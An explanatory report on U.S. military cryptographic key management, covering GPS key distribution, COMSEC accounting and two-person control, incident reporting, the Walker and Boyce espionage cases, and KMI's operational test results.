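A repost of slides from the Space and Missile Systems Center's *Global Positioning Systems (GPS)* briefing gives a count of 57 authorized allied users. The Pentagon's GPS security policy of March 1999 divided the countries with access into four groups, according to DSCA's *LOA Note Regarding Authorized Release and Transfer of Global Positioning System (GPS/PPS)* (2000), a memorandum from the Pentagon's arms sales agency. Under DSCA's *Security Assistance Management Manual (SAMM), E-Change 89*, buyers of the equipment may not service its security modules. They also need written American consent to use the receivers in missiles that can carry more than 500 kilograms beyond 300 kilometers.

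The satellites can send different keys to different users. In a sample schedule from Tyley, one group of satellites broadcasts the American key while others broadcast keys for a coalition or for individual countries. American broadcasts became operational in March 2011, and the briefing listed 2015 as the date for operational allied broadcasts.

Tyley presents the separate broadcasts as a way to serve everyone at once. They would probably also let the United States withhold the next key from one country without affecting the rest. Unless that country had another source of keys, its receivers would eventually lose the encrypted signals, but they could still navigate with the civilian signal. A lapsed chip license might have a harsher effect if the chip had no reduced mode.

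Excluding a single stolen receiver is probably much harder. The name "Group Unique Variable" suggests that a whole group shares the key that unwraps its broadcasts, like the forty ships with the same K. If so, a thief who left the receiver on could keep getting new keys until the United States changed the group's key, and the legitimate users would then need a fill device.

#### What outsiders can see

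Murdoch and a student looked for these broadcasts in public recordings of the satellites' signals. They studied 176 bits of the navigation message that the specification reserves for special messages. Murdoch's later summary, *The Quiet Numbers Station*, published on Bentham's Gaze, corrects some of the numbers in the magazine article and covers 24.09 million observations between 2007 and early 2026. The contents were statistically almost indistinguishable from random data, as encrypted keys should be. From 2011 the satellites changed the message about once a day instead of every 2.5 days.

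The timing fits the start of operational broadcasts, but the government hasn't confirmed that this field carries the keys. Murdoch reads the daily change as a sign of daily keys, which is hard to reconcile with Tyley's monthly rekeying. The satellites may wrap the same monthly key under a different key each day. The black key would then change daily even though the key inside it stayed the same.

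The changes have slowed since May 2022, to about one every 4.2 days by early 2026. Murdoch found no public notice of this. He suggests in *Inside GNSS* that the deliveries may have moved to a newer military signal, or that the keys may now last longer. He can't read the keys because they are encrypted, but anyone with a receiver can observe the delivery schedule.

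## How keys are accounted for and kept under two-person control

A ship's crew with next month's key in the safe must be able to show that the key is still there. The COMSEC system relies on bookkeeping for this, with someone responsible for every key and a record of each handover. The system also forbids anyone from being alone with a Top Secret key.

The U.S. Navy's 2017 manual, EKMS-1E, is the fullest public account of these rules. Military Sealift Command's *Communications Security (COMSEC) Local Element Manager (Using)* (2019) cites a manual called CMS-1 instead. The Navy has therefore probably replaced at least part of EKMS-1E, and some of the deadlines in EKMS-1E may have changed.

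### Serial numbers and accountability codes

If forty ships each receive a canister of the same edition, all forty canisters contain the same keys and carry the same short title. Each has a different serial number, which shows which ship's canister is missing if one is lost.

Most electronic keys have no such number. The U.S. Navy lets the account's software assign them the number 0, and only keys designated "copy none, move once" get a real serial number. A serial number wouldn't help much with most of these keys, because a copied file would have the same number as the original. Instead, the software won't confirm an edition as destroyed until the manager has accounted for every copy issued.

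Each item also has an accountability legend (AL) code. There are five:

| Code | Form | Who tracks it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL 1 | Physical | Central office of record, from production to destruction | By serial number |
| AL 2 | Physical | Central office of record, from production to destruction | By quantity |
| AL 4 | Physical | The account, once it has reported receipt to the central office | By quantity |
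| AL 6 | Electronic | Central office of record, from production to destruction | Through electronic reports |
| AL 7 | Electronic | The facility that generated it | Through local records |

The agency that produces an item assigns its code, which sets the minimum standard for tracking it. The code is independent of classification, which determines how staff store and handle the item, so an unclassified item can still be AL 1.

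Counting by quantity is weaker than counting by serial number. If an account should have ten copies of an AL 2 manual and somebody swaps one for a copy from another account, both accounts still have the right number.

A manager can't remove a key from central tracking by converting it from paper to electronic form, because an AL 1 key becomes AL 6 and an AL 4 key becomes AL 7. But keys from field generators other than the key processor have no AL code.

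### The SF-153 and the chain of receipts

Standard Form 153, the COMSEC Material Report, is the basic accounting record. Staff use versions of it, on paper or electronically, to report that they have generated, transferred, received, inventoried or destroyed COMSEC material.

When one account ships a canister to another, it encloses a paper SF-153 and sends electronic copies to the recipient and, for centrally tracked items, to the central office. The receiving manager checks the contents against the form, then sends back a receipt for the whole shipment or, if something is missing, an exception report that leaves out the missing item. Either report also goes to the central office, which can start a search if it has a record of a transfer but no receipt.

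Two other versions of the form cover items that don't match the accounting records. A "possession report" adds an item that arrived without proper papers. A "relief from accountability" report removes an item that has no transfer or destruction record. A dishonest or embarrassed manager could use a relief report to hide a loss, which is presumably why it needs NCMS's approval in advance. A relief report usually accompanies a report of a security incident.

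Inside the command, the manager issues keys only against a hand receipt, which the U.S. Navy calls a local custody document. These receipts are the only record of who in the command has what. Two people must sign for physical Top Secret material or a readable Top Secret key in a fill device, while one signature is enough for Secret and below. Anyone who has signed for material must return it for reissue before leaving for more than 30 days, although the commanding officer can extend this limit to 60 days.

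The account's software numbers transactions in sequence. At the end of each year, a manager draws a line under the last entry on the printed log, writes that no further numbers were used, and signs it. This makes it harder to add a backdated transaction later.

### Inventories and page checks

The account must inventory everything it holds twice a year and whenever the commanding officer or the manager changes, so a new manager doesn't have to rely on the old manager's word for what is in the safe.

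The central office starts an inventory by sending the account a request. Staff then look at each item, and a witness who signs the inventory must have seen every item. The software also lists the differences between the account's database and the central one. If the central office lists canisters 18 and 19 and the account lists only 18, somebody has to find out whether a destruction report for canister 19 never reached the central office or the canister is missing.

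A manager could steal a canister and delete it from the account's database so that the database still matched the safe. The central database would still list the canister if it was AL 1, but the central office might not notice a missing AL 4 canister because it doesn't keep a continuous record of the AL 4 material the account holds.

Page checks supplement the inventory, which shows that a codebook is in the safe, by showing that nobody has torn out a page. Managers must make sure page checks happen, and clerks may help with them. Tape in a canister is harder to check because operators pull out the segments only as they need them.

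At a watch station such as a radio room, the oncoming supervisor and a witness inventory the COMSEC material at every change of watch, so staff could notice a missing item within hours. An item that disappeared from the manager's safe just after an inventory might go unnoticed for up to six months, unless someone needed it sooner.

### Witnessed destruction

A superseded key can still decrypt old messages that an enemy has recorded. The U.S. Navy requires users to destroy a key as soon as possible after its cryptoperiod ends, and always within 12 hours. If a canister contains several copies of each segment, they must destroy each copy immediately after use, except the last.

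There are several exceptions:

- Aircraft crews can wait until they finish flying.
- If a holiday lasts more than 72 hours, or nobody is on duty to do the work, users can wait until the next duty day.
- Users of equipment that encrypts messages before transmission may keep the key for up to 72 hours, in case a message arrives late.
- Managers can hold editions they never issued until the end-of-month destruction. The deadline for this is five days after the end of the month in which the edition was superseded.

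Two cleared and authorized people must destroy physical keys together, except in an extreme emergency such as an enemy attack. If the key is still in the manager's safe, the two people are a witness and either the manager or an alternate. Staff must burn key tape to white ash or put it through an NSA-approved disintegrator, and then punch holes in both sides of the empty canister. Putting a key in a burn bag doesn't count as destroying it. Crews at sea can shred superseded tape and scatter it in the ship's wake if they are at least 12 nautical miles from land.

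For some electronic keys, a machine log replaces the witness. A manager can delete a key from the account's computer without a witness because the software records who did it. When users delete a key from a fill device that keeps an audit trail, two of them verify the deletion before signing the monthly report. A manager or supervisor later checks the audit trail. Older fill devices have no audit trail, so two people have to watch the deletion.

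If the account's computer fails and the manager restores it from a backup tape, any electronic keys destroyed since that backup reappear, and the manager has to destroy them again.

Accounts report the destruction of AL 1, AL 2 and AL 6 items to the central office at least once a month. Local destruction records are required for all Secret and Top Secret items but optional for AL 4 and AL 7 items at lower classifications.

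### Two-person integrity

Under two-person integrity, at least two authorized people must be present whenever anyone handles certain keys. They must stay in constant view of each other and of the key. Each must also be "capable of detecting incorrect or unauthorized security procedures" in the task, so each must understand the work.

The Navy applies the rule to three kinds of material:

- Top Secret keys marked CRYPTO
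- fill devices and other media containing a readable Top Secret key
- equipment from which somebody could extract a Top Secret key

In an operational radio room, the two-person rule covers even an empty fill device if someone could use nearby equipment to load it with a readable Top Secret key. The U.S. Army's *ATP 6-02.75* (2020) also has a section on two-person integrity, so the rule isn't unique to the Navy.

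#### Safes and combinations

When nobody is using the keys, they go into a safe or vault that no one person can open. The usual lock needs two combinations, A and B. Only the manager and alternates may know the combinations, and none of these people may know both. No one person may change both combinations, or test both after a change. If someone learns both, staff must change them, inventory the contents and report an incident. Staff must also change the combinations when a person who knows one no longer needs access, and at least every two years.

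Staff write down each combination, wrap it in aluminum foil and seal it in its own envelope so that others can open the lock if a combination holder is ill or dead. The commanding officer can order an emergency opening with at least two people present.

The U.S. Navy allows both envelopes to be stored in the same single-lock container and doesn't require two people to handle them. Someone with access to that container could open both envelopes and then the safe. The seals would reveal this at the next monthly inspection, but by then the thief could have had weeks to use a copied key.

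For equipment in use, the Navy also accepts a cage or a bar with two locks, or a camera system that somebody can watch constantly.

#### Exceptions

Units such as Marines and special forces are exempt from two-person control while operating in the field, and so are the communications staff of admirals deployed away from headquarters. Aircrews don't need a second person while loading keys inside the aircraft. The Navy doesn't give reasons, but a small team in the field probably can't spare two people for every key change.

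The largest exemption is for keys classified Secret or below. These don't need two-person integrity, even if they are marked CRYPTO, unless a local or higher command requires it. Encrypted Top Secret keys are also exempt in many situations. One operator can generate a Top Secret key on the key processor and needs a second person only to take it out in readable form.

The account's recovery keys don't need two people either.

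### How this differs from splitting a key

Two-person integrity protects a complete key with two locks or by having two people watch it, while cryptographic key splitting divides the key into shares that are each useless alone.

The simplest method uses a random string. Suppose the key is 10110110. A computer picks the random string 00111010 and gives it to Alice. It then compares that string with the key bit by bit, as in the toy cipher for wrapping keys, and gives the result, 10001100, to Bob. Comparing Alice's share with Bob's the same way recovers the key. Each share alone is a random string, so its holder can't work out the key from it, however much computing power they have.

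If Alice loses her share, the key is gone. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a more flexible method in 1979. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three people must be able to recover it. The computer picks a random slope, say 3, and calculates y = 7 + 3x, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The shares are the values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 2 and 5. The holders of 10 and 2 can subtract to get the slope (2 − 10 = −8, which has remainder 3), then subtract the slope from 10 to get the value at x = 0, which is the secret, 7. The holder of 10 alone learns nothing about the secret, because for every possible secret there is exactly one slope that fits her share.

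A burglar who breaks into a two-combination safe gets the whole key, but stealing one share of a split key reveals nothing about it. The people holding the shares can also be in different cities. But if they combine their shares to rebuild the key, whoever controls the computer that does it can copy the key, so they still need a way to watch each other. Threshold signing avoids this by producing a signature without ever rebuilding the private key.

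Splitting a key doesn't replace the second person's judgment. Two people at a safe can each see what the other is doing with the key, but someone holding a share of the key in another city may approve a request without knowing whether it is legitimate.

### Who runs an account, and who checks them

The U.S. Navy requires each account to have a manager and at least one alternate. For Top Secret accounts, it strongly recommends two more alternates, so that at least two people know each of the safe's two combinations. If two people know combination A and the other two know combination B, four of the six possible pairs can open the safe, so the others can still open it when one person is on leave.

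A manager must be a commissioned officer, an enlisted member of at least grade E-6 (a petty officer first class in the Navy), or a civil servant of at least grade GS-7. Alternates can be one grade lower. Both managers and alternates must be U.S. citizens cleared for the most highly classified material the account may hold. Anyone a previous command removed from COMSEC duties for poor performance is ineligible. A commanding officer can grant temporary access before a security investigation is complete, except to keys that protect the most restricted intelligence.

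The commanding officer must sign each appointment letter personally, and a new commanding officer must sign new ones within 60 days. Higher authorities may not consider the letters very important. STIG Viewer's *COMSEC Account Management* (2026), a copy of a Pentagon checklist, lists the lack of a formally appointed person as a low-severity finding, though one that could lead to loss or compromise.

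Managers take a 15-day course. If no place is available, Navy and Coast Guard managers can start work after completing a job qualification checklist and take the course within 90 days, while alternates have 180 days. If a manager is absent for more than 60 days, the command must appoint a new one. The manager holds training at least monthly for everyone who handles COMSEC material. Witnesses must have a clearance and know the relevant procedures, but they have no formal qualification standard like the ones for managers and users, which is a weakness because the system depends on the second person recognizing a mistake.

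The account manager inspects at least one local element each month and assesses the whole account twice a year. The commanding officer makes spot checks at least quarterly and may delegate no more than half of them. The Navy describes the commanding officer's active involvement as the single common factor in preventing major security failures, though it doesn't publish data to support this. Commands must also have procedures for reporting significant changes in the lifestyle, finances or discipline of people with access.

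The account has a formal audit every 24 months. An auditor must complete the managers' course and an auditing seminar, observe one audit, and conduct two under supervision. Auditors repeat the seminar every three years.

These audits are only partly independent. The auditors work outside the account but within the naval services, and the command directly above the account may conduct the audit itself instead of leaving it to NCMS's regional teams. The regional teams also train account staff and offer a practice visit before the audit, whose results normally go only to the command and NCMS. Managers assess their own accounts using the same criteria as the auditors, which are in Naval Communications Security Material System's *EKMS-3E* (2017). This probably helps honest managers fix problems early, but it also lets dishonest managers know what the auditor will look for.

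### One month's key, from receipt to destruction

Suppose the voice key for the forty ships is Top Secret and AL 1. Each copy of the July edition is a canister of tape with 31 daily segments, and one ship receives the copy with serial number 18.

1. **Shipment.** The sending account puts a paper SF-153 in the package and sends electronic copies to the ship and the central office.
2. **Collection.** The ship's manager and another cleared person collect the package from the courier. They stay with it until it is in an approved safe.
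3. **Receipt.** Two people with written authorization open the package and compare the short title, edition and serial number with the SF-153. The manager sends an electronic receipt to the sender and the central office. If the ship keeps a paper receipt, it must be signed too.
4. **Storage.** One person opens combination A and another opens combination B. There is a separate log for each combination, in which staff record every opening and closing. The canister stays in reserve.
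5. **Issue.** Shortly before July 1, the manager confirms that the edition is the right one for July and that the radio room's staff have the necessary clearance and authorization. Two of them sign a hand receipt and take the canister to their own two-person safe.
6. **Use.** Each day, two operators pull out that day's segment and load it. The supervisor and a witness check the canister at every change of watch.
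7. **Daily destruction.** After each segment expires, two people destroy it and sign the local destruction record.
8. **Final destruction.** If the last segment expires at midnight on July 31, they have until noon on August 1 to destroy it. They also check that the canister is empty and punch holes in it.
9. **Report.** The radio room reports the destruction to the manager, who checks the record and includes serial number 18 in the account's next destruction report to the central office. The commanding officer may also have to sign the account's copy.

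Step 7 alone requires 62 signatures for one canister, or 2,480 for the forty ships. The work takes a lot of staff time, and people who sign a routine form every day may stop watching closely.

### What the rules would miss

An inventory checks the contents of a safe against a list, so it can detect a missing canister of key tape but not a tape that somebody photographed and put back. The serial number and receipts would still match. An inventory also can't detect that an authorized user has copied a readable electronic key onto a device outside the accounting system. The Walker ring sold copied keys for years while the Navy had this kind of accounting system.

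Destruction is another weak point. Two people could sign the destruction record for a segment but keep the tape. Once the central office receives their report, the tape is no longer expected to be in the safe, so later inventories won't reveal that it's missing. An auditor can find a missing signature or a late report, but can't tell from the ash which segments were burned.

Two-person integrity is supposed to prevent key theft by forcing a thief to find an accomplice. If one cleared person in a thousand would steal a key, and each person's willingness to steal were independent of their partner's, only one pair in a million would consist of two thieves. But colleagues' willingness to steal isn't independent, because they work together for months, know each other's debts and grievances, and can recruit each other.

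A thief may not need an accomplice if the second person sometimes fails to watch. Suppose the second person is honest but fails to watch properly one time in twenty. If the operators handle a segment once a day for 31 days, the chance of at least one lapse is 1 − 0.95^31, or about 80 percent, so a patient thief who works regular shifts would probably get an opportunity within a month.

A thief normally doesn't have to wait to copy a Secret key, because no second person is present. The main protections are then the honesty of the people with access and delivery methods that never give them a readable key. A short cryptoperiod helps less against a thief who still has access, because he can copy the next key too.

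## How keys are compromised and replaced

On the morning of July 10, before loading that day's key, the radio operators on one of the forty ships can't find their canister. It still holds 22 daily keys. Somebody may have burned it by mistake or sold it. Until the fleet staff know which, they have to assume that an enemy can listen to all forty ships.

### Incidents and lesser faults

The U.S. Navy calls a missing canister a COMSEC incident. There are three categories:

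- Physical incidents include loss, theft, tampering, and unauthorized access or copying. One person alone with a readable Top Secret key counts, and so does a package that arrives with a damaged inner wrapper.
- Personnel incidents include espionage, defection, capture by an enemy and deliberate falsification of COMSEC records.
- Cryptographic incidents are mostly mistakes in using keys or equipment, such as extending a cryptoperiod without permission or loading the same modern key into two devices. A virus on the account's computer also counts.

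The Navy treats a key as lost if a required destruction record is missing, even if the people who burned the key remember doing so. A missing GPS receiver is an incident only if it contains a key.

Less serious faults are called "practices dangerous to security" and are not reported to NSA. Most are reported only to the commanding officer, but three kinds also go to NCMS. One example of these less serious faults is a damaged outer wrapper with the inner wrapper intact. Another is destroying an electronic key late, unless it is a NATO key. Destroying a paper key late counts as an incident.

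The same class includes failures to carry out inventories, self-assessments and spot checks. The commanding officer is responsible for the spot checks and also receives the report if nobody makes them. An auditor might later discover the missed checks, but audits are two years apart.

The Navy tells commands not to punish people for reporting an incident unless they caused it through willful or gross neglect. The person who discovers that a canister is missing may well be the one who signed for it, so a harsher policy would probably produce fewer reports.

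Other services have similar rules. The U.S. Air Force instruction, which implements a national instruction, also covers contractors who get COMSEC support from the Air Force.

### Reporting an incident

The deadline for the first report depends mainly on how soon an enemy could use the key:

| Deadline after discovery | What the incident involves |
|---|---|
| 24 hours | A key in use or due to take effect within 15 days; espionage, theft, tampering or unauthorized copying; nuclear command and control material |
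| 48 hours | A key due to take effect later than that, a superseded key, or a reserve or contingency key |
| 72 hours | Anything else |

The ship's crew therefore has 24 hours to report when somebody last saw the missing canister, what they did to find it, and whether it could have been thrown out with the trash. For keys lost at sea, the U.S. Navy also asks for the depth of the water, where they would most likely wash ashore, and the nationality of any foreign vessels nearby.

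The reporting deadline still applies during an investigation. If an ordinary report might tip off a suspect, the command contacts NSA or NCMS by another secure route. Staff who suspect a hidden recording device must not discuss it in the room where they think it is.

The reporting deadlines start when a loss is discovered, so if a canister disappears just after an inventory, a crew can meet the deadline and still report the loss months after it happened.

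During hostilities, a unit must tell the controlling authority about a lost key immediately. But it doesn't have to file an incident report if the key is due for replacement within 48 hours and nobody suspects espionage. This exemption reduces paperwork during fighting, although an enemy who found the key could still use it to read messages he had already recorded.

NSA collects the reports in a national database and sends trend analyses to other agencies. Every report is classified Confidential or higher, so outsiders can't see how often incidents happen.

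### Who decides whether a key is compromised

The controlling authority normally evaluates physical incidents involving traditional keys. It has ten working days from the first report to send its decision to NSA and the service's monitoring office (NCMS for the Navy). NSA evaluates all cryptographic and personnel incidents, as well as physical incidents that involve tampering, GPS keys or material for foreign users. For modern keys, the command authority makes a preliminary evaluation and sends it to NSA.

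The evaluator decides between "compromise" and "no compromise" on the preponderance of the evidence. The U.S. Navy admits that this is "often a subjective process," and gives default answers for common cases. A lost key is a compromise, even if it turns up again, unless the evaluator can be sure that it was secure the whole time. The verdict on the missing July canister should therefore take minutes. If the ship and the fleet staff instead used all the time they had, about two thirds of the 22 keys would expire before the staff decided.

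If somebody with access to keys goes absent without leave, the command must inventory everything that person could have reached. The default is "no compromise" unless there is evidence of theft, loss or defection. If the person copied the keys before leaving, that default would probably still apply, because nothing would be missing.

Whether a key was compromised can be a close call, as the Navy's sample incident report shows. On a fictional ship, the USS Shellback, a radio operator left a safe shut but unlocked, and one person had access to the keys inside for about ten minutes. Nothing was missing, and only the current segment was outside its canister. A sample closing message about an incident on the same ship records "no compromise." Ten minutes is plenty of time to photograph one segment, so a verdict like this means only that the evaluator thinks copying was unlikely.

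If the controlling authority finds that a key was compromised, it also has to organize the replacement. A busy staff therefore has a reason to find no compromise, which is probably a good argument for having defaults.

### Emergency supersession

Most keys change on a schedule. After a compromise, the controlling authority can order an emergency supersession instead. The following steps are partly inference from the roles in the Navy's manual:

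1. The fleet staff choose a replacement. The August edition is the obvious candidate if the ships already hold it in reserve.
2. They tell all forty accounts which edition to stop using, which one to load and exactly when to change. They use another secure circuit, because whoever has the July keys may be listening to the voice net.
3. The ships change over together.
4. The accounts destroy what is left of the July edition and report it.
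5. The staff assess what the ships discussed on the net between the last sighting of the canister and the changeover.
6. They order another edition to replace the August keys that they have used early.

The timing in step 2 is a trade-off. Each hour of delay lets an enemy decrypt another hour of communications, but changing keys too early cuts off ships that haven't yet received the order.

### Compromised key lists and revocation lists

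If each device has its own modern key, the other devices can keep their keys when one is stolen. The command authority sends the stolen key's identification number to NSA by the fastest secure means, and NSA adds it to the Compromised Key List. The public documents don't explain how equipment uses the list, but presumably a device refuses to set up a secure call with any device whose key is on it.

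Such a list wouldn't work for the July voice key because all forty ships have identical copies, so blocking the thief would also block the fleet. The same problem may explain why loading one modern key into two devices is an incident, since an entry on the list would no longer identify a single device.

A certificate revocation list does a similar job for public-key certificates. To withdraw a certificate before it expires, an authority puts the certificate's serial number on a list, then dates and signs the list. A device that receives the certificate checks the list's signature and date and looks for the serial number. An authority may revoke a certificate even if no key has been stolen, for example because an account manager has changed jobs. KMI maintains both kinds of list, and the Department of Defense also planned for it to offer compromise recovery over the web.

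Either list protects only devices that have a recent copy. If a telephone gets a new list once a week, it may still accept a stolen key for up to seven days after the updated list is published. The thief might also try to block the updates. The designers then have to decide whether a telephone with an old list should keep accepting keys, which helps the thief, or refuse all calls, which lets anyone who can block the updates shut down the network.

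### The Walker ring

Reports, verdicts and lists help only after someone notices a problem. John Walker sold Navy keys for about 17 years, and the people who managed the keys didn't catch him.

Walker was a Navy communications center operator and cryptographic technician. According to an internal NSA history published by the National Archives, he first contacted the Soviets in January 1968. He mainly supplied keys for the KW-7, which encrypted messages between ships and to and from shore. He and his associates also supplied keys for the KW-37, which the Navy used for broadcasts to the whole fleet, and for the KL-47 and KG-13. Walker eventually admitted providing keys for the Nestor voice equipment that American forces used in Vietnam.

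Walker had 72 hours to destroy a key after it expired, and he copied the key cards before destroying them, so nothing went missing. Every few months he left the copies at a hiding place for a Soviet agent to collect. The Soviets could use the expired keys to decrypt messages they had already recorded, but not future ones. They also needed a cipher machine. North Korea captured the USS Pueblo, with a working KW-7 aboard, the same month Walker made contact with the Soviets, and the NSA history cites "ample indirect evidence" that the machine went to a research center south of Moscow.

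Walker retired from the Navy in 1976 and lost his access. By then he had recruited Jerry Whitworth, who did the same kind of work and kept copying keys for Walker to pass on. Walker also recruited his brother Arthur and his son Michael, who stole Navy documents.

NSA suspected a problem before it had heard of Walker. It learned that the KGB had created a department to recruit foreign code clerks, with twenty agents working full time on North Americans. A study led by David Boak, NSA's head of COMSEC, concluded that keys were highly vulnerable. NSA also found that the Navy was sending six times as much traffic through the KW-7 and KW-37 as was safe against codebreaking. In response, technicians started designing a circuit board to strengthen the KW-7. The board would have made codebreaking harder, but it wouldn't have stopped anyone who already had the keys.

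#### How the FBI caught him

In November 1984, Walker's ex-wife Barbara told the FBI that he was a spy. She was an alcoholic, and the FBI did nothing at first. Agents in Norfolk took her more seriously and asked NSA to look at Walker's personnel file. NSA replied that if he was a spy, the United States had a big problem.

The FBI tapped his phones, and on May 19, 1985, agents followed him to a country road near Poolesville, Maryland, where he left a package of classified documents. They took the package, then lured him out of his motel room at 3:30 a.m. by telling him somebody had hit his car.

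The Soviets had paid Walker more than a million dollars and Whitworth about $400,000. Walker pleaded guilty, received two life sentences plus ten years, and testified against Whitworth, who got 365 years.

#### How much damage the ring did

The NSA history at the National Archives calls the ring "almost certainly the most lucrative espionage operation the Soviets ever had," but the evidence conflicts on how much they read. Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB officer who defected in 1985 and soon went back, said that thousands of people had worked on the material and decrypted more than a million messages. In 1994, a Russian who said he had run the effort put his staff at 25, described their daily output as low, and said he knew of no other group working on the material.

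The history doesn't establish how much of the material the Soviets read, though it suggests that much of it may have gone unread because of Soviet bureaucracy. The Navy's signals intelligence units used different keys, so their messages were probably safe.

The Soviets could have done the most damage with the keys in a war, which never happened. A 1989 assessment from the U.S. Naval Institute compared the losses with the codebreaking of the world wars, including Britain's reading of German naval messages in the Atlantic. An expert witness at Whitworth's trial spoke of damage to the strategic balance. These are judgments about what the Soviets could have done with the keys, so they could be right even if only 25 people were reading the messages in peacetime.

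*John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System* (Schneier, 2009) reproduces the abstract of a 2005 master's thesis by Laura Heath, a U.S. Army major, on why one sailor, John Walker, could defeat the fleet broadcast's security. Heath dates the start of the spying to 1967. She found that too many people had access to the keys, that personnel investigations were cursory, often late and based on hunches, and that audits could not detect illicit copying "even in theory."

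Heath also found that many organizations shared responsibility for security, which allowed gaps to develop between them. Dividing control of keys among separate bodies could create the same problem. It makes it harder for one body to abuse a key, but each may assume that another is watching the people who handle it.

#### What changed afterwards

According to the history at the National Archives, the case led to a 1988 decision to emphasize two-person control and added to the pressure for electronic keys. NSA sped up its modifications to the KW-7 and promised to replace older machines sooner with the KG-84, which could take electronic keys. The Navy had run only two basic nets, one for the Atlantic and one for the Pacific, and it broke them up.

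Walter Deeley, NSA's chief of communications security, told the Senate Intelligence Committee that he was bringing back a special clearance for people who handled keys. It required a polygraph test without lifestyle questions. He went ahead despite doubts about whether he had the authority.

Two-person control would have been the most direct obstacle to Walker, who could copy key cards alone. The shorter destruction deadline in the Navy's 2017 manual, normally 12 hours, would have made much less difference, because copying a card takes minutes.

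### Christopher Boyce at TRW

Contractors can have the same access as sailors. In 1975, TRW, which made surveillance satellites for the CIA, hired Christopher Boyce, a college dropout and the son of a former FBI agent. According to Time's *Solo Flight*, he soon had "top secret" and "crypto" clearances and was sending coded messages from TRW to CIA headquarters.

Boyce suggested to a friend, Andrew Daulton Lee, that they sell secrets to the Soviets. Lee talked his way into the Soviet Embassy in Mexico City (Los Angeles Times, 2025). Crime Library, a true-crime website and not a strong source on technical matters, says he brought cards and a foot of paper tape for the KG-13 and KW-7 and left with $250. If that's right, the Soviets were buying keys for the same two types of machine from two unconnected groups of Americans.

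Christopher Boyce was arrested in 1977 and sentenced to 40 years (Batvinis, *Christopher Boyce*, FBI Studies, 2015). At his trial, he said that security at TRW "was a joke" (press clipping filed as the CIA's *Boyce/Lee Case*). In 1985 he told a Senate subcommittee that staff drank in the vault during working hours and kept rum behind the cipher machines (Los Angeles Times, 1985). He said they mixed banana daiquiris in the code-destruction machine, and that the project's security manager sometimes joined them.

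Boyce had an obvious reason to blame his employer. But if he was telling the truth, requiring a second person in the vault would have done little to protect the keys, because the other people there no longer treated them as something to guard.

### What a short cryptoperiod limits

Suppose a net carries 1,000 messages a day and an enemy records all of them. One stolen key exposes 1,000 messages for each day of its cryptoperiod, so changing keys more often limits the loss. But an insider who copies every new key exposes 1,000 messages a day for as long as he has access, however often the keys change.

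| Cryptoperiod | Messages exposed by one stolen key | Messages exposed by an insider who copies every key for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,000 | 365,000 |
| 1 week | 7,000 | 365,000 |
| 30 days | 30,000 | 365,000 |
| 1 year | 365,000 | 365,000 |

Changing keys daily instead of monthly cuts the loss from a single theft by a factor of 30, but it doesn't reduce the loss from an insider who copies every key. He has to copy 365 keys a year instead of about 12.

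That extra copying may help a little. If he works one day in three and can reach only the key in use that day, daily keys limit him to about 122,000 messages a year. With monthly keys, he would be on duty at some point each month and could copy every key. But if he can reach a whole month's supply at once, changing the key daily does not help.

Dividing the net works better against him. If the same traffic ran over four equal nets with separate keys, and he had access to only one, he would expose about 91,000 messages a year. Catching him sooner would reduce that number proportionally, and delivering keys in a form he can't read would also help.

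### What recovery requires

The fleet staff can replace the July key quickly only if somebody made a replacement before the canister disappeared and stored it where the thief couldn't reach it. If the ship kept its August canister in the same safe, the staff can't trust the August edition on any of the forty ships, because they all hold the same keys. The staff would then need a later edition or a new key.

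The replacement key then has to reach every device. Radio is fastest, but it isn't safe if the thief also has the key-encryption key, and it can't reach a ship out of range. In those cases, somebody has to carry the key to the device. The same difficulty could arise with a public key fixed in a chip.

The staff also need a list of every holder, or they won't know whom to tell. The central office has one for a centrally tracked canister. If an operator passed the key to other ships by radio, the only list may be a log in the radio room. The U.S. Navy classes failure to keep that log as a practice dangerous to security, but doesn't require anyone to report it outside the command. A controlling authority might therefore not learn that the list is missing until it needs to replace the key.

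## How KMI performed in operational tests

To replace a lost key quickly, an account manager must be able to log in to KMI, order a new key and receive it. In early tests the software crashed every few hours, and for years managers' login devices failed too often. NSA also had too few trained people to help managers who got stuck.

The Joint Interoperability Test Command (JITC), a Defense Department test organization, ran the operational tests with key managers from the services and other agencies. DOT&E then judged whether KMI was effective, suitable and secure. "Effective" means users could do their work, such as ordering a key and transferring it to another account. "Suitable" covers reliability and upkeep, including training, spare parts and the help desk. "Secure" means KMI's computers and networks could withstand attacks, and presumably doesn't cover the mathematical strength of the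 ciphers.

These are the tests since 2012 on which DOT&E published a verdict or put one off:

| Test | Who took part | Effective | Suitable | Secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–August 2012 | 17 sites | "Potentially" | No | Undetermined |
| January–February 2013 | 13 sites and the central infrastructure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| April and July 2015 | 69 users | Yes, with some problems | No | Not fully assessed |
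| June–July 2017 | Number not published | Yes | Day to day, but not long term | No public verdict |
| April–June 2018 | Number not published | Postponed | Postponed | Postponed |
| May–June 2019 | Number not published | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| October 2024–January 2025 | Number not published | Yes, except over-the-network keying | No | Not yet tested |

### The first tests

KMI had nearly 1.2 million lines of contractor-written code when testing began, according to DOT&E's *Key Management Infrastructure (KMI) Increment 2* article for fiscal 2011. NSA certified the system as ready even though engineering tests had already shown that the software was too unstable for operational use and that the login tokens were unreliable.

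In late March 2011, key management experts from the services began a planned six weeks of realistic tasks. The program office stopped the test after three weeks because the experts couldn't complete most of the tasks. The computers at the accounts averaged three hours between serious failures, against a target of 1,107 hours. A manager working eight-hour shifts would have had two or three failures per shift, instead of about one every 138 shifts.

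The testers recorded more than 200 high-priority deficiencies. During the test, the program office asked to install a new software version to stop the frequent reboots, but it broke functions that had worked before. The office then declared the test complete, although the testers had succeeded with only about 30 percent of the scenarios. DOT&E concluded that the contractor, which was producing two new versions a week, wasn't checking carefully enough whether each version still did what the last one had done.

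In a second test, from August 24 to September 20, 2011, typical users worked with KMI at their own sites. The software was noticeably more stable. The users liked KMI and thought it was a major improvement on EKMS, and the Advanced Key Processor was more reliable than expected. But the testers repeatedly failed to convert an account's official records from EKMS to KMI. DOT&E recommended that KMI proceed to its next test but warned that it wasn't mature enough for full operational use.

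JITC held that next test from July 9 to August 10, 2012. DOT&E called KMI only "potentially" effective, mainly because moving accounts from EKMS was difficult. Staff had to set up network encryptors and private network connections by hand, and data errors and poor connectivity caused long delays. Once an account had moved, its users could do their work and gave KMI good reviews. They could order asymmetric keys through KMI, although another system still produced the keys.

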